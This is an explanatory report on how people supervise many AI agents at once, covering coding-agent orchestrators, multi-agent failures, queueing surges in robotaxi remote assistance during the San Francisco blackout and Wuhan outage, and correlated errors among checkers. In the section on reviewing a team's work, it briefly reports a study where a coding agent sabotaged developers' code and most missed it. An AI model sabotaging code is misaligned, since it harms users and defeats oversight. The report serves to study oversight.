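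Mathematics suits an orchestrator unusually well, because software can check every step of a proof. A person still has to check that the definitions and theorems mean what they should, but doesn't have to read the proofs. An online shop has no equivalent check. Its code may build and pass every test but still charge customers the wrong amount in a case that nobody tested.

### Running several agents by hand

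Long, Shi and colleagues (*ParallelPilot*, 2026) interviewed 14 developers and researchers who regularly ran several coding agents at once. Eight of them usually ran three sessions, and most ran between two and four. One had also handed small, isolated problems to 20 sessions in the cloud.

They started extra sessions mainly to fill the time they would have spent waiting for the first. One person who ran five or six no longer had to wait, because some agent almost always had a question or needed redirecting. All 14 said that coordinating and monitoring the sessions added work. Eleven divided the work so that agents wouldn't change one another's output, and one had found that reconciling overlapping changes took longer than doing the jobs one after another. They most consistently missed errors and requests for clarification, the signals that need a quick response. The operators in Cummings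 and Mitchell's aircraft experiment had the same problem.

For short exchanges, the fan-out formula gives a limit of about three sessions. Anthropic's *Measuring AI agent autonomy in practice* (2026) found that Claude Code typically works for about 45 seconds before it finishes, asks a question or is interrupted. If a user needs 20 seconds to read the result and reply, fan-out is 45/20 + 1, or about three. The 20 seconds is a guess, and larger jobs leave the user free for much longer. By January 2026, one in a thousand stretches of work lasted more than 45 minutes.

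Long and colleagues then built ParallelPilot, a tool to help people supervise several sessions. A language model reads the list of jobs and the code, points out jobs that would edit the same file or depend on one another, and proposes a plan, which the developer can change. While the agents work, the tool keeps a summary of each one's work. A dashboard shows their progress and flashes when an agent has stalled, hit an error or asked a question.

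Sixteen developers tried the tool in August 2026. Each spent up to 20 minutes on six jobs with it and up to 20 minutes on six jobs for a different app without it. Half used the tool first. The jobs had the same structure as those for the shop, with one pair that shared a file, one pair that had to be done in order and one policy decision.

| Average per developer | Without the tool | With the tool |
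|---|---|---|
| Jobs completed, out of six | 4.19 | 5.69 |
| Jobs completed per minute | 0.272 | 0.445 |
| Most agents in use at once | 2.31 | 3.25 |
| Effort of tracking agents (1 to 7) | 4.63 | 2.75 |
| Noticing when agents finished or needed help (1 to 7) | 3.63 | 6.19 |
| Feeling in control (1 to 7) | 3.94 | 4.31 |
| Success in redirecting agents (1 to 7) | 3.94 | 4.13 |

Throughput rose by 63%, and developers ran about one more agent at the busiest moment. Developers' ratings of how well they noticed problems rose by more than two and a half points, but their ratings of their control and their success at redirecting agents barely rose. Those small rises could easily be chance, although a study of 16 people can miss a modest improvement.

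Some of them suggested this was because the dashboard saved them from working out what an agent was doing each time they switched to its session. That work had kept the details fresh, and one admitted to "not thinking as hard" with the dashboard. Something similar may have happened to Wang and colleagues' operators, who missed more victims when the robots chose their own routes.

Some of the developers finished all six jobs both with and without the tool. They took 15.9 minutes without it and 12.4 with it, so the human time per job fell from about 2.6 minutes to 2.1. This is close to the measure one would want, but the developers didn't have to review or merge the code, and Long and colleagues only lightly checked that the finished jobs matched real changes in the code. They also recruited the developers from their own company, and nearly all were fairly new to running agents in parallel.

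ParallelPilot is also a tool for a human supervisor. The agents didn't coordinate with one another, and the developer still approved the plan and answered every question. The study is therefore good evidence that people benefit from help with planning and tracking, but only indirect evidence about orchestrators. The results may understate the value of planning, because six of the eight developers who started with the tool later applied what they had learned when working without it, for example by asking which jobs shared a file.

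Other evidence also suggests that dividing work carefully helps. Long and colleagues cite *When Parallelism Pays Off* (Yang, Nie and colleagues, 2026), in which coding agents whose software took more account of dependencies finished about twice as fast, cost 35% less and passed more tests. The savings were in machine time and money, but the agents may also have needed less human time if fewer conflicts reached a person.

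### Does an orchestrator improve the work?

An orchestrator that saves an hour of supervision but produces worse code may cost the developer more than an hour of repairs. The experiment by Kim and colleagues, in which teams ranged from far better to far worse than a single agent, is the best evidence on the quality of the work. They compared a single agent with four kinds of team:

- independent agents, which all attempt the task, after which software joins their answers without comparing them;
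- centralised teams, where an orchestrator hands out parts of the task, checks the results and combines them;
- decentralised teams, where agents debate with one another and settle on an answer;
- hybrid teams, which have an orchestrator but also let the agents talk to one another.

| Task | Single agent's success rate | Relative change with independent agents | Relative change with an orchestrator |
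|---|---|---|---|
| Financial analysis | 35% | +57% | +81% |
| Finding information on the web | 32% | −35% | 0% |
| Office tasks | 63% | −11% | −1% |
| Fixing software faults | 52% | −15% | −3% |
| Command-line tasks | 34% | +2% | −19% |
| Planning in the game Minecraft | 57% | −70% | −50% |

Financial analysis is easy to divide among agents. One can read the news about a merger while another reads the company's filings and a third works out the effect on its operations. In the Minecraft task, by contrast, a single agent looks up the recipe for a wall, moves the stones into place and crafts the wall. The orchestrated team assigned one agent to research the recipe and another to check the inventory, which every agent could already see. It wasted much of its computing budget on messages.

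The 3% loss on software is too small to mean much. Kim and colleagues used only 20 faults per model and team design, so each success rate could be off by about 20 percentage points. Every design had the same total computing budget, so each member of a team had less computing power than a single agent. A company that uses an orchestrator to put more computing power into a job might get better results.

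The orchestrated teams beat the independent agents on five of the six tasks. However, the independent agents don't represent a developer's separate sessions well. A developer gives each session a different job and reviews the results, whereas these agents duplicated one another's work and nobody chose among their answers.

The experiment's best-known figures are that independent agents amplified errors 17.2 times and centralised teams 4.4 times. These figures are estimates of extra computing work, which Kim and colleagues derived from the agents' records and attribute to coordination failures, so they don't show a fourfold difference in mistakes. The 17.2 is hard to interpret even as a measure of extra work, because the independent agents never communicated and the study records no coordination failures for them. The failure rates are much closer together. Averaged over all the tasks, independent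 agents failed 63% of the time, centralised teams 54% and single agents 53%.

The kind of error also matters to the person checking the work. Kim and colleagues call it an omission when an agent forgets or ignores something established earlier. The omission rate was 24.1% for independent agents and 8.3% for orchestrated teams, presumably because the orchestrator could see the whole task. Orchestrated teams also made a new kind of error, such as misreading one another's messages or doing conflicting work, at a rate of 1.8%. The rate of these errors was 12.4% in hybrid teams, where the agents also talked among themselves. If these rates hold for other work, a developer would do better with an orchestrator than with a team in which all the agents talk to one another.

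Teams also leave a longer record for the developer to read when finding out why something went wrong. A single agent took about 7 rounds of reasoning per task, an orchestrated team about 28 and a hybrid team 44.

Kim and colleagues found that extra agents generally stopped helping once a single agent could solve about 45% of the tasks. Today's leading models are much better than the best ones they tested, such as GPT-5 and Claude Sonnet 4.5, so they should gain less from teamwork on these tasks. But people also give current models much larger jobs, which may be easier to split. Kim and colleagues tested teams of up to nine agents, and no experiment cited here tested a larger team.

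### Failures that start between agents

When an orchestrator replaces the developer as the link between agents, information can get lost in new places. Cemri, Pan and colleagues (2025), in *Why Do Multi-Agent LLM Systems Fail?*, had six experts help analyse seven popular systems for running teams of agents on more than 200 tasks. The teams' advantage over single agents was often minimal. The failures came in 14 kinds, which fall into three groups:

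- Specification failures come from how somebody set up the task or the team. The orchestrator might tell an agent to build the checkout but leave out that customers must log in.
- Misalignment between agents includes failing to pass on information or to ask for it. The agent that builds the browsing record might change its format without telling the agent that builds the recommendations.
- Verification failures happen when the team doesn't check its work properly. The orchestrator might see that the shop's pages load and declare the job done without trying a purchase.

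A single agent can also misread its instructions or skip a test, but misalignment occurs only between agents. It is particularly hard for a reviewer to catch, because the browsing record and the recommendations may each look correct on their own. A developer with separate sessions can also forget to tell one agent what another has changed, but that developer took part in both conversations. With an orchestrator, as Mitchell and colleagues point out, exchanges among agents that plan, act and evaluate can obscure critical information before any person sees the output.

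The agents in this study date from early 2025 and were much less capable than today's, so some of the failures are probably rarer now, but they still occur often enough for researchers to classify them. *Understanding Communication Failures in Multi-Agent LLM Systems* (October 2026) sorts the communication failures that occur when agents discuss a problem over several rounds, and suggests using the categories to detect failures early. If that works, software could alert a person before a team finishes a bad job. The paper covers only discussions that ended in a wrong answer, so it can't show how often such software would raise false alarms. It also warns that superficial monitoring could make an unreliable team look trustworthy.

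### Which questions still reach the developer?

Anthropic had its model Claude classify the reasons why Claude Code stopped in 500,000 completed stretches of work. The common ones were:

| Why the agent stopped | Share of stops | Could an orchestrator deal with it? |
|---|---|---|
| To offer a choice between approaches | 35% | Sometimes |
| To get diagnostic information or test results | 21% | Usually |
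| To clarify a vague or incomplete request | 13% | Seldom |
| To ask for credentials or access | 12% | Only if a person has already granted them |
| To get approval before acting | 11% | Only if a person has delegated it |

The last column is a judgement, not data. An orchestrator can run a test and send back the result, but it can't easily clarify a vague request, because it has only that request to go on. If the orchestrator handled all the requests for test results and half of the choices between approaches, the developer would receive almost 40% fewer questions.

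Some of that saving could be lost later. If the orchestrator chooses an approach that the developer would have rejected, the developer finds out at review, when several agents may have already built on it. Asking the developer about the approach first might have taken 30 seconds and could have prevented an hour of rework. The developer therefore needs to spend time at the start explaining to the orchestrator which choices matter to them.

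Claude Code also asked for clarification more than twice as often on the most complex tasks as on the simplest. Yet people may give complex work less attention. Among agents that Anthropic's customers had built, a person appeared to be involved in 87% of actions on the simplest tasks but only 67% on complex ones. One explanation is that approving each step becomes impractical when there are many steps. If so, agents receive less oversight on complex tasks even though they don't need less.

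Human attention can also fall for reasons unrelated to teamwork. Between August and December 2025, the average number of times Anthropic's staff stepped in during a Claude Code session fell from 5.4 to 3.3, while the agent's success rate on their hardest tasks doubled. The agent seems to have needed less attention, but better models, better software and more practised users could all have contributed. A company that introduced an orchestrator in August and measured the change in December might have credited the orchestrator with a drop of almost 40% that would have happened without it.

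### Reviewing a team's work

Orchestrators leave the final review to the developer, and people already take shortcuts when they review a single agent's work. The developers interviewed by Dhanorkar and colleagues often treated passing tests as a guarantee that the code was correct. According to Mitchell and colleagues, developers also treat an agent's plan as a faithful account of what it will do. Both habits save time, but they are riskier with an orchestrator because the plan passes through another agent before it is carried out, and testing each part separately may not reveal that two parts are incompatible.

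Developers can't realistically read everything their agents write, either. Long and colleagues cite Anthropic data showing that one task produces about 3,200 words of output. At an average reading speed of 238 words a minute, that takes more than 13 minutes to read, so a developer with three agents would need about 40 minutes to read the output of one task from each. An orchestrator's summary could cut this to a minute or two, but the developer would then have to trust the summary.

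Long and colleagues also cite *Coding with "Enemy"* (Ye, Zou and colleagues, 2026), an experiment in which 94% of more than 100 developers failed to notice that a coding agent had sabotaged their work. When a monitor warned them, 56% still accepted the malicious code. In most of those failures, the developers barely reviewed the code.

The stages of supervision also affect one another, according to *The Work Behind Delegation* (2026), which observed 19 experienced developers and had them draw diagrams of how they supervised coding agents. Developers had to keep the agent's behaviour in line with what they wanted, enforce standards beyond getting the task done, and maintain their own understanding of the work. An orchestrator could help with the first two, but it may make the third harder because the developer no longer sees the questions and small corrections through which that understanding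 develops.

Evidence from field trials outside programming is mixed. Long and colleagues cite a six-week trial in which people who oversaw three research agents at once struggled with the amount of information. They also cite three trials of DoubleAgents, each a week long, in which agents took over much of an event organiser's coordination. Support for monitoring the agents made review easier and saved time in those trials. However, an organiser may be able to judge a draft invitation or a guest list at a glance, which is seldom possible with a change to a checkout's code.

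### Minutes per accepted change

None of the studies cited here measures human minutes per accepted result while varying only coordination. Kim and colleagues varied coordination, but no people supervised the agents. Long and colleagues timed people, but gave them a supervision tool and left out code review. Anthropic counted interruptions and interventions, each of which may take five seconds or half an hour. Anthropic also puts the average user's time with Claude Code at 20 hours a week, but that figure doesn't measure how much sound work resulted.

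A hypothetical calculation for the online shop shows why the missing measurement matters. Suppose a careful developer spends 10 minutes reviewing each of the six changes, whether the agents work separately or as a team, and the orchestrator cuts the other work by more than half.

| Human time | Separate agents | Orchestrator |
|---|---|---|
| Planning and instructions | 12 min | 5 min |
| Watching and switching | 15 min | 5 min |
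| Answering questions | 10 min | 6 min |
| Resolving conflicts | 8 min | 2 min |
| Reviewing six changes | 60 min | 60 min |
| Total | 105 min | 78 min |
| Per change, if the developer accepts all six | 17.5 min | 13 min |

The orchestrator cuts the developer's work before review by 60%, but total work by only 26%. That saving disappears if each review takes four and a half minutes longer because the developer knows the code less well. It also disappears if the developer can accept only four of the orchestrator's six changes, since 78 minutes for four changes is 19.5 minutes each, not counting the time to repair the other two.

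Better automatic checks would reduce the human attention needed in both arrangements, but they would also increase the orchestrator's percentage saving. If reliable tests let people safely halve their review time, the total would be 75 minutes with separate agents and 48 minutes with an orchestrator, and the orchestrator's saving would rise from 26% to 36%. This is probably why an orchestrator is so attractive for mathematical proofs, where software does most of the checking.

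## What happens when many agents need help at once?

Agents that need little human attention on an average day may still need a lot of it within a single hour. The Erlang loss formula is a poor guide to such surges because it assumes that agents ask for help independently. That assumption failed for robotaxis in San Francisco in December 2025 and in Wuhan, China, three months later, when many of them needed help at once.

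### Seventy people for 3,000 cars

In February 2026, the robotaxi company Waymo had about 70 remote assistance staff on duty at any time for a fleet of 3,000 cars, according to its *Advice, not control* (2026). That is about 43 cars per person, but staff answer questions from the cars rather than each watching 43 of them. When a car's software is uncertain about something, it sends a question, someone who is free answers, and the software decides whether to follow the advice.

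Many of the 3,000 cars are also off the road at any moment. The fleet drove just over four million miles a week, or about 24,000 miles an hour. If a car on the road averages 15 mph, including stops, about 1,600 cars were driving at a typical moment, or 23 for each person on duty. At an average of 20 mph, there would be 17 cars per person, and at 12 mph, 28.

The fleet has since grown to between 4,000 and 4,500 cars in October, according to *Waymo Plans to Increase Its Robotaxi Fleet Fivefold* (Herger, 2026). *Waymo’s California Rides Hit A Record, But Empty Miles Are Piling Up* (Hubbard, 2026) reports about 1.5 million driverless rides in California in September, the most Waymo has recorded there in a month. Waymo may have hired more remote staff or reduced the number of questions, so the ratio could now be higher or lower than it was in February.

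The offered load also depends on how often the cars ask for help. US Senator Edward Markey asked seven developers of self-driving vehicles for this figure, and all seven refused to give it, according to his office's *Remote Back Seat Operators*. The truck developer Aurora replied that the frequency "varies" (Interiano, 2026, *Aurora Responses to Request for Information*). In its letter to Markey, Waymo withheld its request rate and its ratio of operators to vehicles as confidential, but said that requests per mile have fallen over time and that the car resolves the "vast majority" of its questions before anybody answers.

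If the 70 people are busy half the time, an average of 35 are helping at any moment, which across 1,600 cars is 1.3 minutes of help per car per hour. If requests were independent, the number of busy people would typically vary by about six around that average, and by the loss formula, fewer than one request in ten million would arrive when everyone was busy. The real margin is smaller because Waymo sends each request only to staff with the right certification. Even so, random timing alone is very unlikely to occupy a whole team of this size.

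### The blackout in San Francisco

On 20 December 2025, a power failure hit nearly a third of San Francisco and put out many traffic lights. Waymo's cars treat a dark light as a four-way stop, where drivers take turns. They went through more than 7,000 dark lights that day, according to Waymo's *Autonomously navigating the real world*. Sometimes a car sent remote staff a request to confirm that it could go, and waited at the junction for the answer.

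Waymo (2026) described the day in a filing to the California Public Utilities Commission, which regulates robotaxi services. The city's transport agency replied two weeks later, also on behalf of the police, fire and emergency departments, in SFMTA's *Reply Comments of the San Francisco Municipal Transportation Agency* (2026). The two filings give this timeline:

| Time | Event |
|---|---|
| 12:00 pm | The first traffic lights go dark |
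| 2:20 pm | Firefighters reach the substation that caused the outage and have to move a Waymo car that is blocking traffic |
| 3:00 pm | Waymo starts to recall some cars because its own facilities have lost power |
| 5:00 pm | Requests for confirmation rise far above normal, and answers slow down |
| 5:14 pm | An ambulance sets out, meets a stopped Waymo car and arrives 40 minutes late |
| 5:55 pm | Waymo suspends its service |
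| 6:00–8:00 pm | The city receives the largest number of reports about driverless cars |

Between noon and 11 pm, 829 Waymo cars spent time in the affected area. They made 1,593 stops of two minutes or more, for a total of at least 53 hours. Over 96% of the stops ended with the car driving on by itself. People had to fetch the remaining cars, up to 64 by the city's estimate.

The 96% includes cars that drove on after a remote worker answered, so it doesn't show that the cars managed without people. Waymo's count of 1,593 stops also includes some caused by ordinary congestion rather than dark traffic lights, and the company argues that only an expert review of each stop could show whether the car needed help. The city had no access to the data for such a review, or even to the length of each stop. Axios' *Waymo stays mum on stalled robotaxi numbers and blackout timeline* (2026) reports that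 Waymo had at first declined to tell the regulator how many cars stalled.

City dispatchers called Waymo's hotline for first responders 31 times between about 3 and 8 pm. They spent a total of 2 hours and 36 minutes on these calls, mostly on hold, and one call lasted 53 minutes. The dispatchers were already handling about 40% more emergency calls than on an average day. According to SFCTA's *Autonomous vehicle driving in South of Market*, an account of a later city hearing, Waymo said the surge in requests from cars had delayed the hotline as well.

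A count of Waymo's remote staff would leave out the time of the dispatchers and of the firefighters who moved cars by hand. The legal scholar Bryant Walker Smith, in *On Waymo's Traffic Jams*, argues that first responders are in effect subsidising driverless cars. A company that counts only its own staff's time can therefore report little human oversight while people outside the company do part of the work.

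The city identified 42 incidents involving driverless cars between 2 pm and midnight, compared with six the previous Saturday. In seven of the 42, a Waymo car blocked public transport. The city believes that its staff were too busy to record many others, but it acknowledges that it can't fully separate the effects of the cars from those of the blackout. The car at the substation was in the way more than two hours before requests surged, so slow answers from remote staff probably don't explain every incident.

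### The same surge with 60 agents

In the example with 60 agents, each agent asks for two minutes of help once an hour, and five supervisors miss 3.7% of the requests. If a blackout makes each agent ask once every 12 minutes, the offered load rises from 2 to 10. The recursion then gives B(1) = 0.909, B(2) = 0.820, B(3) = 0.732, B(4) = 0.647 and B(5) = 0.564, so five supervisors miss 56.4% of the requests.

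| | Normal hour | Surge |
|---|---|---|
| Requests per hour | 60 | 300 |
| Offered load | 2 | 10 |
| Requests that find nobody free | 3.7% | 56% |
| Failures per hour | 2.2 | 169 |

When agents send five times as many requests for help, more than 75 times as many are missed. But if the surge lasts one hour a month, the share of requests missed over the whole month rises only from 3.7% to 4.0%, so a manager who looks at monthly averages could easily overlook the problem.

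Waymo's cars kept waiting when nobody was free to answer. If the 60 agents do the same, the five supervisors soon have no idle time and, at two minutes per request, answer 2.5 requests a minute. After getting help, an agent runs for 12 minutes before it needs help again, so only 2.5 × 12 = 30 agents are running at any moment. Of the 30 that have stopped, five are getting help and 25 are waiting, for an average of 10 minutes.

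The queue also lasts longer than the problem that caused it. If the power comes back and the agents return to one request an hour, the supervisors need another 14 minutes to clear the 25 agents still waiting. In a city, clearing the queue would probably take longer, because stopped cars delay other traffic, including the crews sent to fetch them.

### Requests that come in groups

A common cause can do nearly as much damage without adding any work if it makes the usual requests arrive together. Daw, Hampshire and Pender model a support centre that receives tasks in batches, and they compare the number of busy operators to the water level in a reservoir. Each batch raises the level at once, and the water then drains, faster when the level is higher. The height of the dam represents the number of operators employed, so a batch overwhelms the operators when the water rises above the dam. Daw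 and colleagues use the chance of this happening to work out how many operators to employ.

When the 60 agents' requests come in six groups of ten an hour, five supervisors miss at least half of them. To find the exact share, suppose the groups arrive at random times and let m be the average number of busy supervisors. Each group takes every supervisor who is free, so the supervisors start 6(5 − m) requests an hour. A busy supervisor finishes 30 an hour, so together they finish 30m. In the long run these must be equal:

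6(5 − m) = 30m, so m = 5/6

The supervisors answer 30 × 5/6 = 25 of the 60 requests and miss the other 35, or 58%. That is slightly worse than in the blackout, even though the offered load is still only 2 and each supervisor is idle five-sixths of the time. Ten supervisors would still miss 17%. Bringing the miss rate back to 3.7% would take 16 supervisors, compared with five when requests arrive independently.

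Groups also remove much of the advantage of a large pool. If there were always enough supervisors, the number busy would typically vary around its average, a, by

√(a(n + 1)/2)

where n is the size of each group and the lengths of requests follow an exponential distribution. With n = 1 this is √a, the figure for independent requests. Larger groups increase it because requests that start together also tend to be in progress together. If every event affects a sixth of the fleet, the groups grow with the fleet:

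| Agents | Average number of supervisors busy | Typical variation, independent requests | Typical variation, groups of a sixth of the fleet |
|---|---|---|---|
| 60 | 2 | 1.4 | 3.3 |
| 300 | 10 | 3.2 | 16 |
| 600 | 20 | 4.5 | 32 |

When requests for help arrive independently, a fleet ten times as large needs only about three times as many people in reserve, but when they arrive in groups, it needs nearly ten times as many. A company that expands within one city, where one blackout can affect most of its cars, shouldn't expect the savings from pooling that the standard formula predicts.

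Coordination can still help when many agents ask for help at once, because agents that ask at the same moment for the same reason often need the same answer. If software could combine each group of ten identical questions into one, the supervisors would get six questions an hour instead of 60 and would almost never miss one. This works less well in the centre that Daw and colleagues describe, where each task in a batch is a different possible future for the same car and needs its own answer.

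### One rule and one marker

During the San Francisco blackout, Waymo's cars all followed the same cautious rule for requesting confirmation from a person. Waymo had introduced these requests when it had fewer cars, and they had worked in smaller outages. An unnecessary request takes somebody a few seconds, which matters little with a few dozen cars, but the requests from hundreds of cars in the same blackout formed a backlog. Philip Koopman, an expert on self-driving car safety, told Fortune (2025) that the cars' software did not appear to have failed, and called the episode an "operational management failure".

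The cars were alike but weren't cooperating, so the blackout is evidence that a common cause can lead similar agents to overwhelm their supervisors. It doesn't show that coordination makes this more likely, and more coordination might have helped. Smith points out that some robotaxis were blocking others, and that such a jam is hard to clear if the company treats each car as independent. Suppose three cars are stopped in a line and the last one asked for help first. If the staff answer requests in the order they came in, they will give the last car permission to go while it is still blocked by the cars ahead. Smith also suspects, though he calls this speculation, that the industry's systems for sorting and assigning requests make delays worse once demand exceeds capacity.

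Waymo's remedy was a form of shared state. The company can now mark a region as having a blackout, which gives cars there the reason the lights are dark. *San Francisco leaders press Waymo on stalled robotaxis during December power outage* (Wang, 2026) reports that a Waymo manager told the city that cars with this information "don't even need to reach out to remote assistance". Waymo also added an internal alert for sudden increases in questions about dark lights, so it can respond sooner. If a marker prevented four out of five requests in the 60-agent example, the load would fall from 10 to 2 and the failure rate from 56% to 3.7%, with no extra supervisors.

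The cars then receive less oversight, but whether they need less depends on what the confirmations achieved. If the staff almost always answered yes, Waymo loses very little by dropping the confirmations. But if the staff would have told a car to wait at one crossing in 1,000, a marker that covers 7,000 crossings removes seven useful warnings.

If a marker is missing or late, the cars go back to asking for help and the surge returns. A marker that covers streets that still have power is more dangerous. Suppose the low sun hides a working traffic light from a car's camera. Without a marker, the car might ask for help, but with one it may treat the light as dead and take its turn as if at a four-way stop, while the cross traffic has a green light and doesn't slow down. Other cars that reach the junction in the same sunlight could make the same mistake. An outdated marker creates the same danger,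 since power may return to one street before the next.

The damage depends on which source a car trusts when the marker and its own cameras disagree. The University of Colorado team's underground robots used one another's maps only for places they hadn't seen themselves, and a similar rule would limit the harm here. A car that clearly sees a working light should obey it, even if the marker disagrees. The rule doesn't help when the car can't see the light, which is when it most needs the marker to be right.

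Companies can also reduce the number of cars that might ask for help. Zoox told Markey that it monitors how busy its remote staff are and, if necessary, offers fewer robotaxis, brings in more people or transfers requests to another centre. Limiting the number of cars works best early. In San Francisco, reports to the city peaked after Waymo had suspended its service, presumably in part because the cars already out still had to get through the dark junctions.

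Another approach is to make a missed request less harmful. Aurora's trucks are designed to pull safely off the freeway if nobody answers. That is harder for a car in the middle of a crowded junction, and Smith writes that a car that pauses in a live traffic lane, where a human driver wouldn't, arguably shouldn't qualify as highly automated. As a last resort, Tesla lets its remote staff drive a stuck robotaxi at up to 10 mph. This may save a trip to fetch the car, but it occupies one person per car, leaving fewer staff to help the others when many need help at once.

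### The Wuhan outage

Just before 9 pm on 31 March 2026, police in Wuhan began receiving reports of driverless taxis blocking the roads, according to Caixin Global's *Baidu’s Apollo Go Robotaxis Suffer Mass Malfunction on Wuhan Roads* (2026). The taxis belonged to Apollo Go, the robotaxi service of the Chinese technology company Baidu. More than 100 had stopped, according to The Star's *China suspends autonomous driving permits after Baidu outage*. Police reported no injuries.

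Some passengers found it much harder than others to reach help. The news site ifeng reported that one passenger pressed the emergency button repeatedly, but the system hung up, and it took more than 20 calls to get through to customer service. Another waited 10 minutes for staff after the car's screen had said they would arrive in five, according to the financial news site FintecDaily. That passenger then asked for help, reached someone within seconds, was told there was a network fault and got out.

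The police suspected a system failure. The Star's *China resumes issuing robotaxi licenses after long freeze* (2026) reported that neither Baidu nor the government had disclosed the details by late July, and FintecDaily reported in September that Apollo Go still hadn't explained the cause. A July commentary on ifeng blames a lost connection between the cars and Baidu's cloud servers, which triggered a rule that made each car stop where it was. This fits what the second passenger heard, but no official account confirms it.

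Waymo's cars in San Francisco could reach their supervisors, who had too many questions to answer in time. If the commentary is right, Apollo Go's cars in Wuhan lost the connection itself, so more remote supervisors wouldn't have helped. When that happens, people have to go to the cars. If it takes someone 20 minutes to reach and move each one, ten people need more than three hours to clear 100 cars.

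It would also be a clearer warning about coordination, because a fleet that depends on a central service for maps, instructions or markers has a shared point of failure. The commentary doesn't establish what the cars were using the connection for, though. Waymo's blackout marker has to reach the cars, and a large power failure can also disrupt mobile networks. The marker is therefore least dependable in the kind of emergency it is meant for, unless the cars receive it before the connection fails.

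The outage also affected companies whose cars had kept running. In April, China stopped issuing new permits for highly automated vehicles, which prevented every operator from adding robotaxis, starting new tests or entering new cities. Regulators finished a review of the whole industry in late June, and by late July some cities were gradually issuing permits again. Apollo Go's service in Wuhan stayed closed for about four months and reopened in August in only some outlying districts.

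A draft national safety standard, completed in June, would require automated cars to handle the situation on their own when communication is unstable or remote help fails. A car could still stop in a bad place, and someone might have to retrieve it, but it would first try to get out of the way. When no supervisor can reach the car, that matters more than the number of supervisors.

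## When do agents that work together make the same mistake?

If agents all confidently make the same mistake, none of them asks for help. Their supervisors may then get unusually few requests and miss the problem, whereas someone would notice if many agents asked for help at once.

Suppose three agents check a supplier's invoice and all approve it, although it is wrong. There are several ways this can happen:

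- The agents run on the same or similar models, and all misread an unusual discount clause.
- They read the same wrong information, such as last year's price list.
- They accept one another's conclusions. One agent marks the invoice as checked, and the others look less carefully.

The discount clause could mislead agents that had never exchanged a message, so coordination doesn't cause that mistake. The price list and the "checked" mark are shared state, and many of the savings from coordination also come from shared state.

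### Why agreement can mislead

Suppose each of three checkers misses 10% of bad results. If they err independently, all three miss 0.1 × 0.1 × 0.1, or 0.1%. Now suppose a fifth of each checker's misses have a common cause, such as a trap that catches all three. The trap accounts for 2% of bad results. For the other 98%, each checker independently misses 8.2%, which keeps its overall rate at 10%. The share that all three miss is then

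0.02 + 0.98 × 0.082³ ≈ 0.0205

Out of 1,000 bad results, all three checkers approve about 20, instead of the one expected if their errors were independent. Adding more checkers with the same weakness would barely help, even if there were a hundred. Testing each checker separately would not reveal the problem, because each one misses 10% of bad results whether or not they share a weakness.

Statisticians describe this loss with an effective number of independent opinions. Let r be the correlation between any two checkers' errors, where 0 means unrelated and 1 means identical. With n checkers, the variance of their average error is 1 + (n − 1)r times what it would be if they were independent, so they are worth only

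n / (1 + (n − 1)r)

independent checkers. Ten checkers with r = 0.5 are worth 10/5.5, or about 1.8.

| Checkers | r = 0.1 | r = 0.2 | r = 0.5 |
|---|---|---|---|
| 3 | 2.5 | 2.1 | 1.5 |
| 10 | 5.3 | 3.6 | 1.8 |
| 100 | 9.2 | 4.8 | 2.0 |

However many checkers there are, the effective number never exceeds 1/r.

The formula describes how much averaging improves accuracy, but it is a poor guide to how often all the agents are wrong at once. In the example with the trap, r is about 0.18, so by the formula the three checkers are equivalent to 2.2 independent ones. That many independent checkers would all miss about 0.6% of bad results, but these three all miss the same 2%.

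### Twenty-seven programs for one problem

Engineers relied on independent errors long before language models existed. In N-version programming, several people or teams write the same program separately, and a vote among their outputs decides the result. The usual argument for the method assumes that the programs fail independently. *An Experimental Evaluation of the Assumption of Independence in Multi-Version Programming* (Knight and Leveson, 1986) tested that assumption.

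Twenty-seven students at two universities each wrote a program that decides from radar data whether to launch an interceptor missile. They had the same specification and were told not to discuss the work. Each program had to pass 200 tests, and Knight and Leveson then ran all 27 on a million more.

Six of the programs never failed, and the rest were right more than 99% of the time. But at least two programs failed together on 1,255 tests, and eight failed together on two of those. Knight and Leveson's test statistic implies that if the programs had the same failure rates but failed independently, at least two would have failed together on only about 126 tests.

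Every common fault in the preliminary analysis turned up at both universities, so the students had not simply learned the same bad habits from the same teachers. Some of the faults were subtle. Three points lie on a straight line if the angle they form is 0 or 180 degrees, and more than one student handled only one of these cases. Four students compared the cosines of angles instead of the angles, which works in exact arithmetic but not with a computer's limited precision. Knight and Leveson suggest that some parts of a problem may be harder than others and lead people working separately to make the same mistake.

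Supporters of N-version programming criticised the experiment. In *A Reply to the Criticisms of the Knight & Leveson Experiment*, the two researchers accused them of misdescribing it. The original paper concluded, fairly modestly, that voting may still help, but by less than it would if the programs failed independently. It also counted a joint failure whenever two programs were both wrong, even if their outputs differed and comparing them would have revealed a problem.

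Ron, Baudry and Monperrus (2026), in *N-Version Programming with Coding Agents*, repeated the experiment with AI programmers. They tried 69 combinations of coding agent, model and programming language, and 48 of the resulting programs passed the 200 tests. On the million further tests, two or more programs failed together 429 times, compared with 115 expected. The most common mistake was computing the circle through three points when the task called for the smallest circle that contains them. Agents from different companies made this mistake, and it occurred in all three languages.

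Voting in groups of three reduced the average number of failures from 387 to 131, which Ron and colleagues consider strong evidence for the method. Much of that improvement comes from outvoting one very bad program, which failed 10,469 times and added 218 to the average for single programs. Voting corrects a program's mistake only if the other two programs in the trio don't make it. If 18 of the 48 programs fail on the same 419 tests, just over 31% of all possible trios contain at least two of those programs, and 31% of 419 is about 131, which matches the average that remained after voting.

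Testing can reveal that programs fail together, but it can't easily rule this out. If three programs each fail once in 1,000 runs and their failures are independent, all three will fail together about once in a billion runs, and checking that would take billions of runs. Butler and Finelli, in *The Infeasibility of Experimental Quantification of Life-Critical Software Reliability*, argue that experiments therefore can't justify assuming independence where lives depend on extreme reliability.

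### Do different models make different mistakes?

A company that runs its checkers on models from different developers may still get shared errors. In *Correlated Errors in Large Language Models*, Kim, Garg and colleagues (2025) measured how often two models choose the same wrong answer when both are wrong. Among 71 models that had answered 14,042 multiple-choice questions, the average was 60%, compared with 33% if they had picked at random among the three wrong options. Among 349 models that had answered different questions, the average was 42%, compared with 13% at random.

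Models from the same company or with the same architecture shared more errors. Accurate models also shared more errors, even when their companies and architectures differed.

Random guessing is a low baseline for agreement on wrong answers, because many questions have one especially tempting wrong answer. Models also sometimes agree on a correct answer that the answer key marks wrong. But when several agents do make the same mistake, it makes little difference to their supervisor whether the question or the models' training caused it.

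Goel, Strüber and colleagues (2025), in *Great Models Think Alike and this Undermines AI Oversight*, constructed a measure that adjusts for accuracy, since two good models agree often just by being right. It is

similarity = (observed agreement − expected agreement) / (1 − expected agreement)

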